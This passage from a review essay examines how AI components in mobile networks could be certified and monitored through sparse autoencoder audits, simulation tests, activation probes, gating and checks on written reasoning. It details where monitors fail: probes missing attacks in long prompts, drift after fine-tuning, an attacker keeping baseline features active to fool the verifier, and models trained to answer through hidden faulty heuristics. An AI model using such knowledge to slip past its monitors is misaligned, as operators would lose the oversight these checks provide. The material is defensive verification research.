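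The measures have other faults. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, examined six scores in SAEBench, the standard test suite for sparse autoencoders. One, targeted probe perturbation, resembles the selectivity test. It removes the features that matter most for recognising one class, such as a profession, and measures how much more this harms recognition of that class than of related classes. In one common setting, the score got worse the longer an autoencoder trained, so an untrained one would have looked better. In another, scores for the same autoencoder varied with the random seed, with a spread equal to 23% of their average. Chanin recommends against using this score at all. The most reliable of the six measures how well a few features predict labels across 113 datasets, but even that score had trouble distinguishing variants of the same design.

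Jiang and colleagues measure the model's own answers instead of separately trained classifiers, so Chanin's finding doesn't refute theirs. But Chanin's finding does mean that a selectivity of 11 shouldn't be treated as a measure of the autoencoder's quality. Jiang and colleagues also measured selectivity with one autoencoder, so we don't know how much the figure would vary if they trained another.

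For certification, it helps to separate the claim that these features matter for handover answers from the claim that they are the model's only representation of the handover condition. If removing the 58 directions destroys the handover answers and leaves most others intact, the first claim holds even if the autoencoder that found them was half random, so most of the criticism does not affect it. The second claim is much weaker, because the component might carry the same condition in other features that the autoencoder missed, and the baseline would then be incomplete. An auditor could test this by repeating the whole procedure with one of the constrained autoencoders. If the selectivity were similar, the particular list of features would deserve little confidence.

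The list also depends on chance. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained several autoencoders on the same activations with different random seeds, paired each feature with its closest counterpart in another autoencoder, and removed them one at a time. A pair passed if the two resulting changes in the model's output differed by at most half the size of the original change. Depending on the setting, between 12% and 70% of pairs passed. None passed when the second autoencoder had random directions, so the test distinguishes learned features from random ones. Li worked with image models, and the figures for a language model could be quite different. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also notes that autoencoders with similar functional behaviour need not have reproducible features.

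Two honest auditors could therefore get different baselines for the same component. The certificate should include the autoencoder, and a second auditor should check whether the verdicts for each concept match, because the individual features probably won't.

A feature can also switch off when the wording of the input changes. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, 2026) reworded texts without changing their meaning and counted how often an active feature stayed active. They mostly used TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model. Common features nearly always stayed on. Rare features, those active on 0.5 to 5% of inputs, stayed on about 65% of the time with 32 active features, the number in the LTE study, and about 50% of the time with 128. A rare feature often barely makes the top 32, so a small change in the scores can push it out.

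Raising the number of active features made this worse but reduced reconstruction error, so a vendor could report a better score for a less dependable autoencoder. A modified training method raised the figure for rare features by about 9 percentage points but did not solve the problem. Signalling logs vary less than ordinary prose, so the effect may be smaller in a network. An auditor can test this by presenting the same measurements in a different order or log format and checking whether the aligned features stay active.

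There is also more constructive work. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a bound that shows when an autoencoder preserves enough of a model's predictions. They replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and run the rest of the model as usual. Their starting point is the inequality

*R*(model) ≤ *R*(reconstruction) + *ε* + Δ*η*

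where *R* is the expected prediction error. *R*(reconstruction) is the error of the model when it runs on reconstructed activations and uses only features that appeared in a calibration set. The term *ε* is the average change in error that the reconstruction causes, *η* is the probability that a new input needs a feature outside the calibration set, and Δ is the largest possible difference in error. The auditor estimates these quantities on held-out data and adds a margin for sampling error.

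The bound was informative for three language models, but "informative" only means better than a model that guesses uniformly among all possible next words, which is a low bar. In Llama-3-8B, an informative bound was easier to obtain at later layers. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also state that their certificate does not establish the meaning or causal role of individual features, which the network audit depends on most. The certificate is still useful as an entry check. An auditor could run the 1,000 held-out LTE tasks on reconstructed activations, and if accuracy fell far below 59.2%, there would be little reason to look for handover features. The *η* term would show when new traffic needs features that the calibration did not cover.

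### Certifying behaviour in simulation

Many operators cannot read a component's activations, but they can test its behaviour before deployment. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a certificate based on simulated behaviour. Its agents work in finance, insurance and healthcare, not in networks or grids. The tests come from an ontology, a formal description of an industry's roles, rules and metrics. For every rule, a generator should produce at least one scenario where the agent has to apply the rule and one where it has to reject a violation. Rules with a numeric threshold get further scenarios just above and below it. A language model then judges the agent's responses. An agent that passes at least 95% of the scenarios is approved, one between 80% and 95% needs a human decision, and one below 80% is rejected.

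Threshold scenarios would work surprisingly well for handover. The rule is to hand over if the neighbour is at least 3 dB stronger, but the invented component from the first section ignores the neighbour's signal. With the serving cell at −98 dBm, one scenario would put the neighbour at −95 dBm, where the correct decision is to hand over, and another would put it at −96 dBm, where the correct decision is to stay. A component that ignores the neighbour has to give the same answer in both scenarios, so it will get one wrong. The tester doesn't need to suspect the shortcut in advance, which weakens the argument that only an internal audit could find it.

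Some shortcuts would still go undetected. If the simulated logs include the label "A3 triggered", a component can pass every scenario by reading the label, without comparing any signals. An internal audit might also miss this, because features that respond to the label are active exactly when the condition holds. To catch it, the auditor would have to include scenarios in which the label is missing or wrong.

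A simulation also tests the software around the model. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent missed two matches on a United Nations sanctions list. They report that the simulation traced the missed matches to a rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. An audit of the model's activations could easily have missed the fault, which was in other software that prepared the names. A network component that receives wrongly smoothed signal values would have the same kind of problem.

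The results so far don't support relying on simulation alone. In the pilot, Tuan and Sanyal generated 1,800 scenarios by four methods and compared them with 125 legal requirements. The ontology-based scenarios covered 48.3% of the requirements, compared with 33.1% for scenarios built from invented user types. Scenarios generated from plain excerpts of the same ontology covered less than the ontology-based ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. When Tuan and Sanyal planted 25 faults in the agents and ran the tests, the four methods detected 40% to 57% of the faults. The ontology-based method had the lowest rate, although it did better when other language models wrote the scenarios.

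No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark, and the mechanism for blocking deployment exists only as a design. The same language model wrote the main set of scenarios and judged the results. The paper discloses that the lead author founded the company that develops the platform. Still, the planted faults provide a measure of how much the method misses. Nobody has published such a measure for mechanistic auditing, although Jiang and colleagues suggest building test components with known faults to obtain one.

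An operator with access to the activations would want evidence from both simulation and an internal audit. Simulation takes less effort to start with and works for components that are not language models. The internal audit makes most sense for decisions where a tester can't easily vary the relevant condition without changing others.

### Why an update can void the certificate

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so a direction that carried the handover condition may carry something else afterwards, or the later layers may stop using it. If the vendor replaces the underlying model with a larger one, the old autoencoder may not accept the new activations. Jiang and colleagues therefore keep the baseline fixed only until the component changes, and then repeat both steps. Tuan and Sanyal want simulation repeated after a change too. Their certificate has a digital signature that ties it to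 one version of the code, the model and the ontology, and a change to any of them invalidates it.

For a network, that list should also include the predicate library. A certificate also needs an expiry date, because the autoencoder may represent the component less faithfully once the radio environment moves away from its training conditions, even without an update. Operators that use a vendor-hosted model also depend on the vendor to tell them when the model has changed.

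A quick comparison showing that an update had left the model essentially the same would save work. A common measure for this is centred kernel alignment, which checks whether inputs that are similar to each other in one version of a model are also similar in the other, and returns a value between 0 and 1. Jiang and colleagues warn that it can stay high while the few features in the baseline change. Suppose the activations consist of 100 independent components of equal strength, and an update replaces the one that carries the handover condition with something unrelated. The linear version of the measure still gives 0.99. It gives exactly 1 if an update rotates all the activations together, even though the directions in the baseline would no longer match the right concepts.

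A useful test has to look at the baseline features themselves. Li's work suggests one possibility. To predict whether two features have the same effect when removed, Li compares what each adds to the activations, using

error = 1 + *r*² − 2*rcρ*

where *c* is the cosine between the two directions, *ρ* is the cosine between their strengths across all inputs, and *r* is the ratio of their overall strengths. Li sets the limit at 0.25. If an auditor applied the old autoencoder to the old and the new version of a component, the directions would be identical and *c* would be 1. A handover feature with the same overall strength but a *ρ* of 0.8 would have an error of 1 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.4 and fail. Li compared autoencoders on unchanged models, so this use is untested. It would also miss an update that leaves the feature alone but changes how later layers use it. A failure would be a good reason to repeat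 the audit at once, but a pass could not replace the removal test.

Jiang and colleagues call repeated audits costly but give no figure. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one high-end graphics processor to train each autoencoder on 500 million tokens, or word fragments. At that rate, training autoencoders for eight layers, as in the LTE study, would take about 96 hours. A small component with a few thousand tasks should need far less.

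For 12 concepts with 400 tasks each, the removal tests would require 24,000 answers, which would take less than seven hours at one answer per second. The component would answer each task once unchanged, once with the aligned features removed and three times with random features removed. Training several autoencoders to check whether the results are due to chance would multiply both the number of answers and the time.

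For a small model, the computing time looks manageable, and the larger burden is probably the human work of relabeling scenarios, investigating failures and signing the report. In the meantime, the operator can keep the old certified version running. That is harder when the update fixes a security hole, because the operator must choose among a certified version with a known weakness, a new version without a certificate, and the conventional logic.

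## What can a verifier read inside the component while it runs?

Certification tests a component on scenarios prepared in advance, but a live network keeps producing new ones. Jiang and colleagues therefore want the verifier to audit every decision of a certified component. The predicates first determine which conditions hold in the current input. The verifier then uses the baseline to look up the features aligned with those conditions (the "governing features") and reads how active they were when the component decided. Finally, it checks whether the decision follows from them.

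### One handover, three verdicts

Take the phone from the A3 example, with its serving cell at −98 dBm and a neighbour that has been at −93 dBm for the whole time-to-trigger. The A3 predicate returns true. If the correct response is a handover, as Jiang and colleagues assume, there are four possible combinations:

| A3 features | Decision | Verdict | Is the decision correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| active | hand over | consistent | yes |
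| inactive | hand over | shortcut | yes |
| inactive | stay | shortcut | no |
| active | stay | routing failure | no |

Only the second row needs a look inside the component, since a plain rule check would catch both wrong decisions.

The three verdicts don't cover the case where the condition is false, for example with the neighbour at −94 dBm, but the A3 features are active anyway. The library has a separate concept for "A3 not triggered", so the verifier could read the features for that concept instead, but Jiang and colleagues don't say what it should conclude if both sets are active.

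They also don't say how many features have to be active. Their autoencoder keeps only 32 features for each list of activations, so the 58 handover features can never all be active at the same point in one layer. An operator would need to set a threshold, such as "at least ten of the 58", using traffic on which the component is known to work. A strict threshold would produce false shortcut verdicts, because rare features sometimes switch off when only the wording of the input changes.

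Nobody has published a test of this per-decision audit on live traffic. The LTE study tested certification instead. Its removal experiment imitates a shortcut by forcing the handover features to be inactive, but accuracy on the handover tasks then fell to 0%. Every imitated shortcut gave a wrong answer, so the experiment contains no example of the second row.

### Why an active feature may not be in use

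When the features are active and the decision follows them, Jiang and colleagues infer that the component based its decision on the handover rule. The removal test supports this inference for handover tasks as a group, but it is weaker for a single decision because activations also carry information that the model isn't using. In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), classifiers trained on activations identified the answer that a hint in the question had suggested with over 86% accuracy, even when the model's written reasoning didn't mention the hint. Determining whether the hint had caused the model to choose its answer required a separate test.

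The same problem could affect the invented component from the first section that ignores the neighbour's signal. Its activations might well reflect that the neighbour is stronger, simply because both signal values are in its input. The runtime audit would then classify its decisions as consistent. Certification should have rejected such a component, but a certified one could start ignoring the signal under new conditions.

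A more direct test is to change the input and see whether the decision changes. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) uses this approach to define a shortcut as an answer that is correct with a hint but incorrect without it. The verifier could apply the one-number change suggested for certification to a live decision by rerunning the component with the neighbour at −94 dBm. This doubles the computation for each decision it checks but needs no access to activations. Jiang and colleagues suggest repeating the removal test on a sample of recent traffic, because an attacker who knows the baseline could keep the baseline's features active while the component decides on another basis.

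Routing failures do occur in language models, at least in a laboratory task. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model had to say whether a conclusion followed from its premises. It answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. But a linear classifier that read its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the gap between the model's output scores for "yes" and "no" gave an AUROC of 0.887. Most of the signal was therefore available without reading the activations, and an operator should try that simpler measurement first.

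### Monitoring mode

In monitoring mode, the network carries out each decision without waiting for the verifier, which only records its verdict. The verifier tracks the share of shortcuts and routing failures over a sliding window of recent decisions and raises an alert when that share exceeds a tolerance the operator has set.

Suppose the component makes one decision per second, the window covers 1,000 decisions, the verifier normally flags 2% of them, and the tolerance is 4%. Then conditions change, and the true share rises to 6%. After *t* seconds, the window contains *t* new decisions and 1,000 − *t* old ones, so the expected share is

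(0.06*t* + 0.02(1,000 − *t*)) / 1,000 = 0.02 + 0.00004*t*

This reaches 4% at *t* = 500, so the alert comes after about eight minutes on average, when the network has already carried out about 30 flagged decisions. Random variation could easily make the alert two or three minutes earlier or later.

A shorter window would be faster but less reliable. With 200 decisions, the average wait falls to about two minutes, but the share would rise above 4% by chance about once an hour. With 1,000 decisions, this would happen only about once every seven weeks. Both false-alert rates assume that flags are independent. In a real network, flags probably come in bursts, for example when a train full of phones crosses a cell boundary, so false alerts would be more frequent.

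Engineers spend time investigating false alerts, and no alert shows its cause. The component may have changed how it makes decisions, or the autoencoder may have become less accurate on the new traffic.

### Gating mode and the fallback

In gating mode, the AI component's decision does not take effect until the verifier has given its verdict. The verifier blocks every decision it flags as a shortcut or a routing failure, and the network uses the conventional handover logic defined by 3GPP instead. When the verifier blocks a good decision, the network loses the AI component's advantage over that logic. A fault that the verifier misses reaches the network in either mode.

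Gating reacts to single flags, so it can't average out errors as a window does. At the example's normal flag rate of 2%, it would block 1,728 decisions a day even though nothing had changed. A phone subject to ten decisions would have an 18% chance of at least one block.

Jiang and colleagues call gating safe because the network always receives a decision that complies with the standard. That works for handover, where a tested alternative is ready to act at once. In a power grid, the fallback may be a person in the control room, who can't make a decision every second. The operator also has to decide in advance what happens if the verifier crashes or responds too late.

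Jiang and colleagues are probably right that the audit adds little computation. Qwen3-0.6B has 1,024 numbers in its residual stream, so the autoencoder needs about 8.4 million multiplications to score all its features at one layer, compared with roughly 600 million for the model itself. Jiang and colleagues hope to reduce this further by computing only the baseline features, but that doesn't quite work because their type of autoencoder has to score every feature to find the highest 32.

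The component's own running time may matter more than the delay from reading its activations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) measured the delay from copying out one layer's activations in a seven-billion-parameter model. For a single input, that delay was too small to detect, while one pass through the model took about 26 milliseconds. A model needs one pass for each word fragment it writes, so at that speed a 20-fragment answer would take about half a second, and an xApp has at most one second. A smaller model would be faster, but nobody has timed gating on a real network platform.

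### Could a plain rule replace the component?

The design has an awkward consequence that Jiang and colleagues don't discuss. The argument here and the possible answer to it are inferences from their design, not published findings.

Suppose a predicate fully determines the correct action and the fallback applies the same rule. If a decision is consistent, the component has followed the rule. If it is a shortcut or a routing failure, the verifier blocks it and the fallback applies the rule. The operator could therefore replace the language model and the verifier with a one-line program that applies the rule and get the same behaviour.

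If the rule is only one consideration among several, the verifier has no known correct action to compare the decision with. If it treated the rule as decisive, it would count a sensible refusal to use a full cell as a routing failure. The verifier can still check whether the component represented the condition, but the component may not be using a feature that is active.

The objection holds against using the verifier to gate decisions that a rule already settles. Monitoring is easier to defend because it can give early warning. An operator would use AI mainly for decisions that no simple rule settles, and those are hard to score. But the same component also makes some decisions that a rule does settle, and the verifier can monitor these as a sample. If the component starts making them without the governing features, its internal processing has changed, and the harder decisions may be affected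 too. A rule running alongside the component would not detect the change until the sampled decisions came out wrong.

This only helps if the component, once it starts taking shortcuts, still decides correctly for longer than the eight minutes or so before an alert. When an operator switches on a new small cell, wrong decisions might start immediately. A gradual change in traffic gives the verifier a better chance of raising an alert in time. It is unknown whether shortcuts on the easy decisions predict errors on the hard ones.

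In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) come closest to testing whether a detector can recognise correct answers reached in the wrong way. They trained models to answer properly when the question contained a name like "Alice" and to use a faulty heuristic when it contained a name like "Bob". Their detectors learned what activations look like on easy Alice questions, then had to pick out the Bob cases among harder questions. The heuristic often gives the right answer, so some of these cases correspond to the second row of the handover table.

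On those cases, a detector that compared activations with their nearest normal examples reached an average AUROC of 0.84 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on Llama 3.1 8B. That is about as good as on the cases where the heuristic gave a wrong answer, which is encouraging for early warning. But performance depended heavily on the task. On Llama, the average across detectors was around 0.9 or higher for arithmetic but only 0.49 for questions about city populations and 0.53 for judging sentiment, even though the model had learned the faulty heuristic on both of these tasks. No detector worked across all models and tasks, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than raw activations.

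A handover comparison resembles arithmetic, so it may be one of the easier cases. But the names may have helped the detectors, and real shortcuts don't come with names. When Johnston and colleagues replaced a single pair of names with 32 different ones, detection got worse or didn't improve on every task but one.

A test of early warning in a network would also need to measure how long before a failure the signal appears. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for a robot controller. It trains a classifier on the controller's activations to distinguish the last 20 steps before each failure from steps that belong to successful runs or come more than 60 steps before a failure. A network operator could do the same with the decisions that precede dropped calls.

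### Activation probes as cheap monitors

The classifiers in several of these studies are activation probes, small models trained to predict a label from another model's activations. A probe needs labelled examples but no sparse autoencoder, and its score is harder to trace to a clause in a specification. AI companies already use probes on live traffic, and these deployments provide the best available evidence on the overhead of reading activations at runtime, although they involve chatbots rather than infrastructure.

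*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built to detect requests for help with weapons of mass destruction. A linear probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode for a month on production traffic of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries. A shadow trial doesn't show how many harmful requests a system misses. The system used about a fortieth of the compute needed to run Anthropic's earlier full classifier on everything. *Exstill* (2026) cites an Anthropic estimate that a cascade of this kind adds roughly 1% to the model's compute.

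The same two-stage design could suit a network. A check of the baseline features, which takes little compute, would run on every decision. A test that takes more compute, such as rerunning the component with one signal value changed, would run only on the few decisions that look suspicious.

A probe can take little compute and score well on average but still fail to give useful alarms. Gao trained probes to predict whether an AI agent would follow a malicious instruction hidden in the output of one of its tools. One probe reached an AUROC of 0.92, but with the threshold set to allow false alarms on 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, while an operator who can tolerate few false alarms uses only the strictest ones. For two other probes, a threshold intended to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% and 20.0% on new tasks.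 The test was small and counted ten attempts at each task together, so the exact figures may not apply to a component that decides once.

Gao also shows that false alarms add up when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, ten checks produce at least one false alarm in 40% of tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰). To calibrate a threshold and be 95% confident that it keeps false alarms below 5%, an operator needs at least 59 independent examples of normal behaviour. A thousand measurements from one phone on one journey wouldn't count as a thousand examples, because they aren't independent.

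Mistakes in tool calls are closer to the errors a network agent might make. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), probes set to catch 90% of such mistakes also flagged about 34% of correct calls on models with 70 billion parameters, and 50 to 60% on models with about 8 billion. In gating mode, these probes would block about a third of the larger models' correct calls. A verifier could still use them to select calls for a second check.

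Gao also points out that a model computes its activations from its input, so in theory they can't contain information about the outcome that an ideal program couldn't extract from the same input. No such program exists in practice, and activations sometimes help a lot. In one of Gao's four settings, recognising high-stakes requests, adding activations to a text-based monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% at the 5% setting. Adding them did not improve detection of the hidden instructions.

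### When the inputs change

A runtime verifier is most useful when conditions change, but its own measurements also become less reliable then. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost of using a language model as the monitor. A simple linear probe, trained on short prompts, missed 13.7% of attacks in short prompts and 99.1% in very long ones. It averaged its score over the whole prompt, so a short harmful request barely affected the score when surrounded by hundreds of thousands of harmless words.

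The fix was to average over ten word fragments at a time and take the highest result. Without any training on long prompts, this probe missed 8.6% of attacks in short prompts and 3.0% in long ones. A network verifier should therefore be tested with logs much longer than those used for certification, especially if it averages feature activity over the whole input.

Better probe design doesn't solve every kind of shift in the data. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers were reliable, then tested them on increasingly unfamiliar data. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. For short answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a simple probe scored 0.63 on familiar data, 0.46 after training on a mix of other datasets, and 0.32 after training on a single dataset from a different task. A baseline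 that needs no training, the probability the model assigned to its own answer, scored 0.57 in all three cases. For long answers, the baseline was no better than chance, but the probe's score fell from 0.32 on familiar data to between 0.03 and 0.12 on unfamiliar data.

The activations still contained the information about reliability. Stacey and colleagues found it with new probes trained on the unfamiliar data, but in a different pattern. The same could happen to a baseline for A3 features, and the verifier would then report shortcuts even though the component still used the condition.

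Probes can transfer poorly even between two sets of mathematics problems. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary probes trained on one set and tested on the other reached an AUROC of 0.63, while a method that describes each activation relative to fixed reference examples reached 0.75.

Smaller changes seem to do less damage. In *Legible Failures* (2026), researchers trained a probe once and then tested it, without adjustment, on the same task with new names, new filler text or more distracting material. The probe still detected mistakes better than the model's own confidence did on all six models, and on five of the six when two such changes were combined. A new log format may therefore be less of a problem than a new kind of service, but an operator would have to test both.

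Model updates cause similar drift. According to *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), probes mostly keep working when the developer stores a model's weights at lower precision, but fine-tuning often makes them unreliable, and only retesting the probes reveals this.

### Decisions that change later inputs

The LTE study used recorded logs, so the model's outputs did not affect its next input. In a live network, each handover changes which cell a phone measures next, so the component gradually changes its own input data.

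Suppose the certification logs come from a network with an event offset of 6 dB and a hysteresis of 1 dB, where phones moved only when a neighbour was more than 7 dB stronger. The new component uses an offset of 3 dB with the same hysteresis, so it moves phones at just over 4 dB. Differences above 7 dB become rare, and most handovers happen between 4 and 7 dB, where the logs contain no A3 events. Features that matched A3 in the logs may be weak in that range, and the flagged share could rise without any fault in the component. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the baseline has to come from traffic the component itself has shaped. An operator could collect it during a limited trial in a few cells, with the conventional logic ready to take over.

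Gating adds another loop. If the component keeps a phone away from a full cell and the verifier blocks that decision, the fallback may move the phone there. The component then sends it back, and the connection starts switching between cells, as the robot dog's did in Singapore. Leaving the fallback in charge of that phone for a minimum time after each block would reduce this switching, but the operator would lose more of the component's benefit.

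None of this is available yet for the tree-based and reinforcement-learning components that the method excludes. For trained neural networks, *RangeAD* (2026) proposes a simpler check that detects when neurons leave their usual range of activity and requires almost no extra computation. This could warn an operator that an input is unusual, but it couldn't show which rule the component had ignored.

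## Can the verifier check the reasoning that a component writes down?

Everything in the previous section requires access to the component's activations, which an operator that buys a closed model doesn't get. *6G Reasoning Agent Societies* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) treats the agents in future mobile networks as black boxes whose internal logic an operator cannot audit. The operator may still receive the component's written reasoning, its tool calls and the results of those calls. A verifier can search this text for faulty logic and false claims, but it is much harder to find out whether the text describes how the component actually reached its decision.

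### A diagnosis to check

In *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Telecom Root Cause Analysis (RCA)*, Zhou, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to diagnose faults in 5G networks. In one sample, a test vehicle's download speed fell to 421 Mbps, below the required 600, and the model had to choose the most likely of seven causes.

| Possible cause | What the record contains | Written explanation |
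|---|---|---|
| M1: fewer than 160 resource blocks (units of radio capacity) on average | 177 | ruled out |
| M2: frequent handovers | 1 handover | ruled out |
| M3: antenna tilted too far down, weak coverage at the far end | tilts of 30 and 9 degrees, height 30.1 m | chosen |
| M4: vehicle faster than 40 km/h | at most 38 km/h | ruled out |
| M5: serving cell and a neighbour have identity numbers with the same remainder after division by 30 | 0 for the serving cell, 20 and 4 for the neighbours | not mentioned |
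| M6: vehicle more than 1 km from the cell | at most 86 m | ruled out |
| M7: a neighbouring cell offers higher throughput | no throughput for the neighbours; the stronger one's signal is 4 dB below the serving cell's | not mentioned |

The answer may well be correct. If the two tilts add up to 39 degrees, the centre of the beam reaches the ground about 37 m from the mast, and the vehicle was up to 86 m away. But the explanation goes straight from ruling out four causes to M3, although three causes were left.

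### Asking a second model

The simplest check is to give another language model, the judge, the task, the evidence and the earlier steps, and ask whether the next step follows. For the diagnosis, a good judge would flag that the explanation doesn't cover M5 and M7. A judge can process free text and detect problems that no rule covers, such as a conclusion about the wrong cell. But its approval shows only that another model found no fault, and the two models may make the same mistakes. *LogicTrack* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes another weakness, which is that such verdicts are inconsistent and can change from one run to the next.

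Judges are not very accurate on single steps either. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) gave seven models 250 records of tool-using agents, with one step to judge in each. When the models judged directly, their balanced accuracy, which gives every possible label equal weight, ranged from 24% to 65%. Asking a model to list its evidence first raised Gemma 4 31B's score from 24% to 64% but lowered Llama 4 Maverick's from 42% to 22%. An operator therefore has to test a judge with the exact instructions it will use, because the same model can score very differently under other instructions.

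### Translating steps into logic

A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. To use one, the verifier has to turn each sentence of the reasoning into a formula. In LogicTrack, a language model splits a step into the facts it uses, its unstated background assumptions, and its conclusion *q*, then writes the facts and assumptions as formulas Φ. The solver tests whether Φ and "not *q*" can be true together. If they can't, the conclusion follows from Φ.

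For the diagnosis, let M1 to M7 each stand for the claim that the corresponding cause is responsible. The premises are that at least one of the seven is true and that M1, M2, M4 and M6 are false. The conclusion is M3. The solver adds "not M3" and finds that the premises are still consistent if M5 is true, so M3 doesn't follow. Adding the cell identity numbers rules out M5, since 0, 20 and 4 have different remainders. The solver then finds that M7 could still be true, because nothing in the record excludes it. This result is more useful than a general complaint about the reasoning, because the operator can see which measurement is missing.

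*VeriCoT* (2025) tries to fill such gaps by having a language model propose a premise that would support the step. Here it might propose "a cell with a weaker signal never offers higher throughput". M3 would then follow, but the premise is false, since a lightly loaded neighbour with a weaker signal can be faster. The solver can detect a premise that contradicts earlier statements, but this one contradicts none of them. VeriCoT can also ask a model judge whether the source material supports the premise, but then the result depends on a judge again.

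The translation can go wrong too. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sequent-Prover* that a solver can succeed on a formula that doesn't mean what the sentence meant. This could happen with the diagnosis. M1 is about the average number of resource blocks, but the value of 177 comes from a snapshot of the worst spot, and it is unclear from the record whether it is an average. A solver would confirm that 177 is not below 160 even if 177 is the wrong number to compare.

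A step that fails the check isn't necessarily wrong. Hu and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 answered 79% of the questions correctly on FOLIO, a set of logic problems in everyday language, yet 76% of its steps didn't pass. On the more artificial problems of ProntoQA, GPT-5-nano answered everything correctly, but 11% of its steps didn't pass. A verifier in gating mode that blocked every unverified step would block many good decisions.

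LogicTrack has the model rewrite rejected steps instead. This reduced Gemini's share of unverified steps on FOLIO to 28%, but its accuracy stayed about the same, at 78%. GPT-4o-mini's average accuracy over eight benchmarks rose from 71% to 78%. Rewriting is a reasonable way to improve answers, but it is less attractive for an audit, because text that a model has revised until it passes is weaker evidence of how the model first reached its answer.

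Speed also limits where an operator can use a solver. Ganguly and colleagues trained a small model to write formulas and query a solver repeatedly. It answered 97% of 7,254 test problems correctly but needed about 12,700 word fragments per attempt. Gao measured 26 milliseconds per fragment on a somewhat larger model, and at that speed each attempt would take more than five minutes. That is acceptable for a recommendation that an engineer will review, but too slow for an xApp that has one second to respond.

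### Comparing claims with records

The third check compares each factual claim with its source, without evaluating the logic. Suppose a grid assistant recommends a switching action and writes that power-flow run 14 puts line 7 at 92% of its limit. The verifier looks up run 14 and confirms that the value is 92%, that it belongs to line 7, and that the run used the current switch positions. If the component cites every number in a fixed format, an ordinary program can do all of this quickly.

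A match with the record shows that the component reported its evidence correctly, but not that the measurement was true or that nothing was omitted. Every reading behind the 5G diagnosis matches the record, so the diagnosis would pass.

When several agents exchange messages, the verifier can also check whether the sender had any evidence for a claim. Chergui and colleagues do this using the public list of counters that each agent reads. In their example, an agent that reads only signalling and mobility counters rates the user-traffic load at 70 out of 100, and the check flags the claim because the agent has no traffic data. A second agent, which does have traffic data, reads the message and reports a load of 52, although its own counters would have put the load near 35. According to Chergui and colleagues, the second claim passes because the agent has counters for traffic. A stricter check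 that recomputed the score from those counters would find the 17-point gap, but not its cause.

They prove a general version of this. They measure, in bits, how far each message departs from what the sender's own counters support. The departure of all the messages together equals the sum of the individual departures plus the total correlation, a measure of how much the messages depend on one another. Checking messages one at a time misses the total correlation. In a test with five agents built on Mistral 7B, it made up 10% of the overall departure when the agents didn't communicate and 23% when every agent read every other agent's messages. A verifier should therefore record which messages an agent had read before it made a claim.

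### Finding the stage that failed

Steps that are fine individually can still fail to fit together. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, address this with a scheme from software engineering, the V-model, which pairs each design stage with a test of the same scope. Their system divides an agent's task into three levels, and each level has its own verifier. The 5G fault could look like this:

| Level | Network example | What its verifier checks |
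|---|---|---|
| Requirement | explain the slow downloads on this road and propose a fix | whether the final answer meets the request |
| Plan | find the cause, identify the cell, calculate a new setting | whether the results fit together, for example whether the new setting is for the cell with the fault |
| Single step | fetch the antenna tilt of the serving cell | whether the tool returned a valid tilt for that cell |

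Each verifier starts with a gate, a fixed program check such as "the result is a number". If the question needs a model judge, the judge then reviews whatever passed the gate. A controller enforces the verdict, so the agent can't overrule it. After a rejection, the agent repeats only the work at the rejected level. After a set number of rejections, the system declines to answer and names the level that failed. An operator who sees "plan" in the log can tell that repeating the tool call is unlikely to help.

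This works only if the verifier for the right level exists and detects the fault. Afoud and Wu give an example in which an agent was asked about an Italian navigator who explored the east coast of a continent for England. The continent was the one where a certain person was born, and the agent had to name the navigator's son. The agent found the birthplace, then looked for a navigator connected with it and got the wrong man. Its next step was to find who had explored the east coast of "the region" in the previous result, but that result was a person. Every result was non-empty, had the type its step required and appeared in a source, so all the single-step checks passed. A plan-level gate could have rejected the chain because a step that needed a region had received a person.

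The pilot study did not include that plan-level verifier. Afoud and Wu compared five versions of an agent, all using a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They did 47 runs in total on five questions, each of which required linking four facts from 20 paragraphs. "Guards" are loop controls, such as refusing to repeat an identical tool call.

| Version | Runs | Correct | No answer | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
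| Plain agent | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Plain agent with planner | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Guards and gates | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Guards, gates and planner | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
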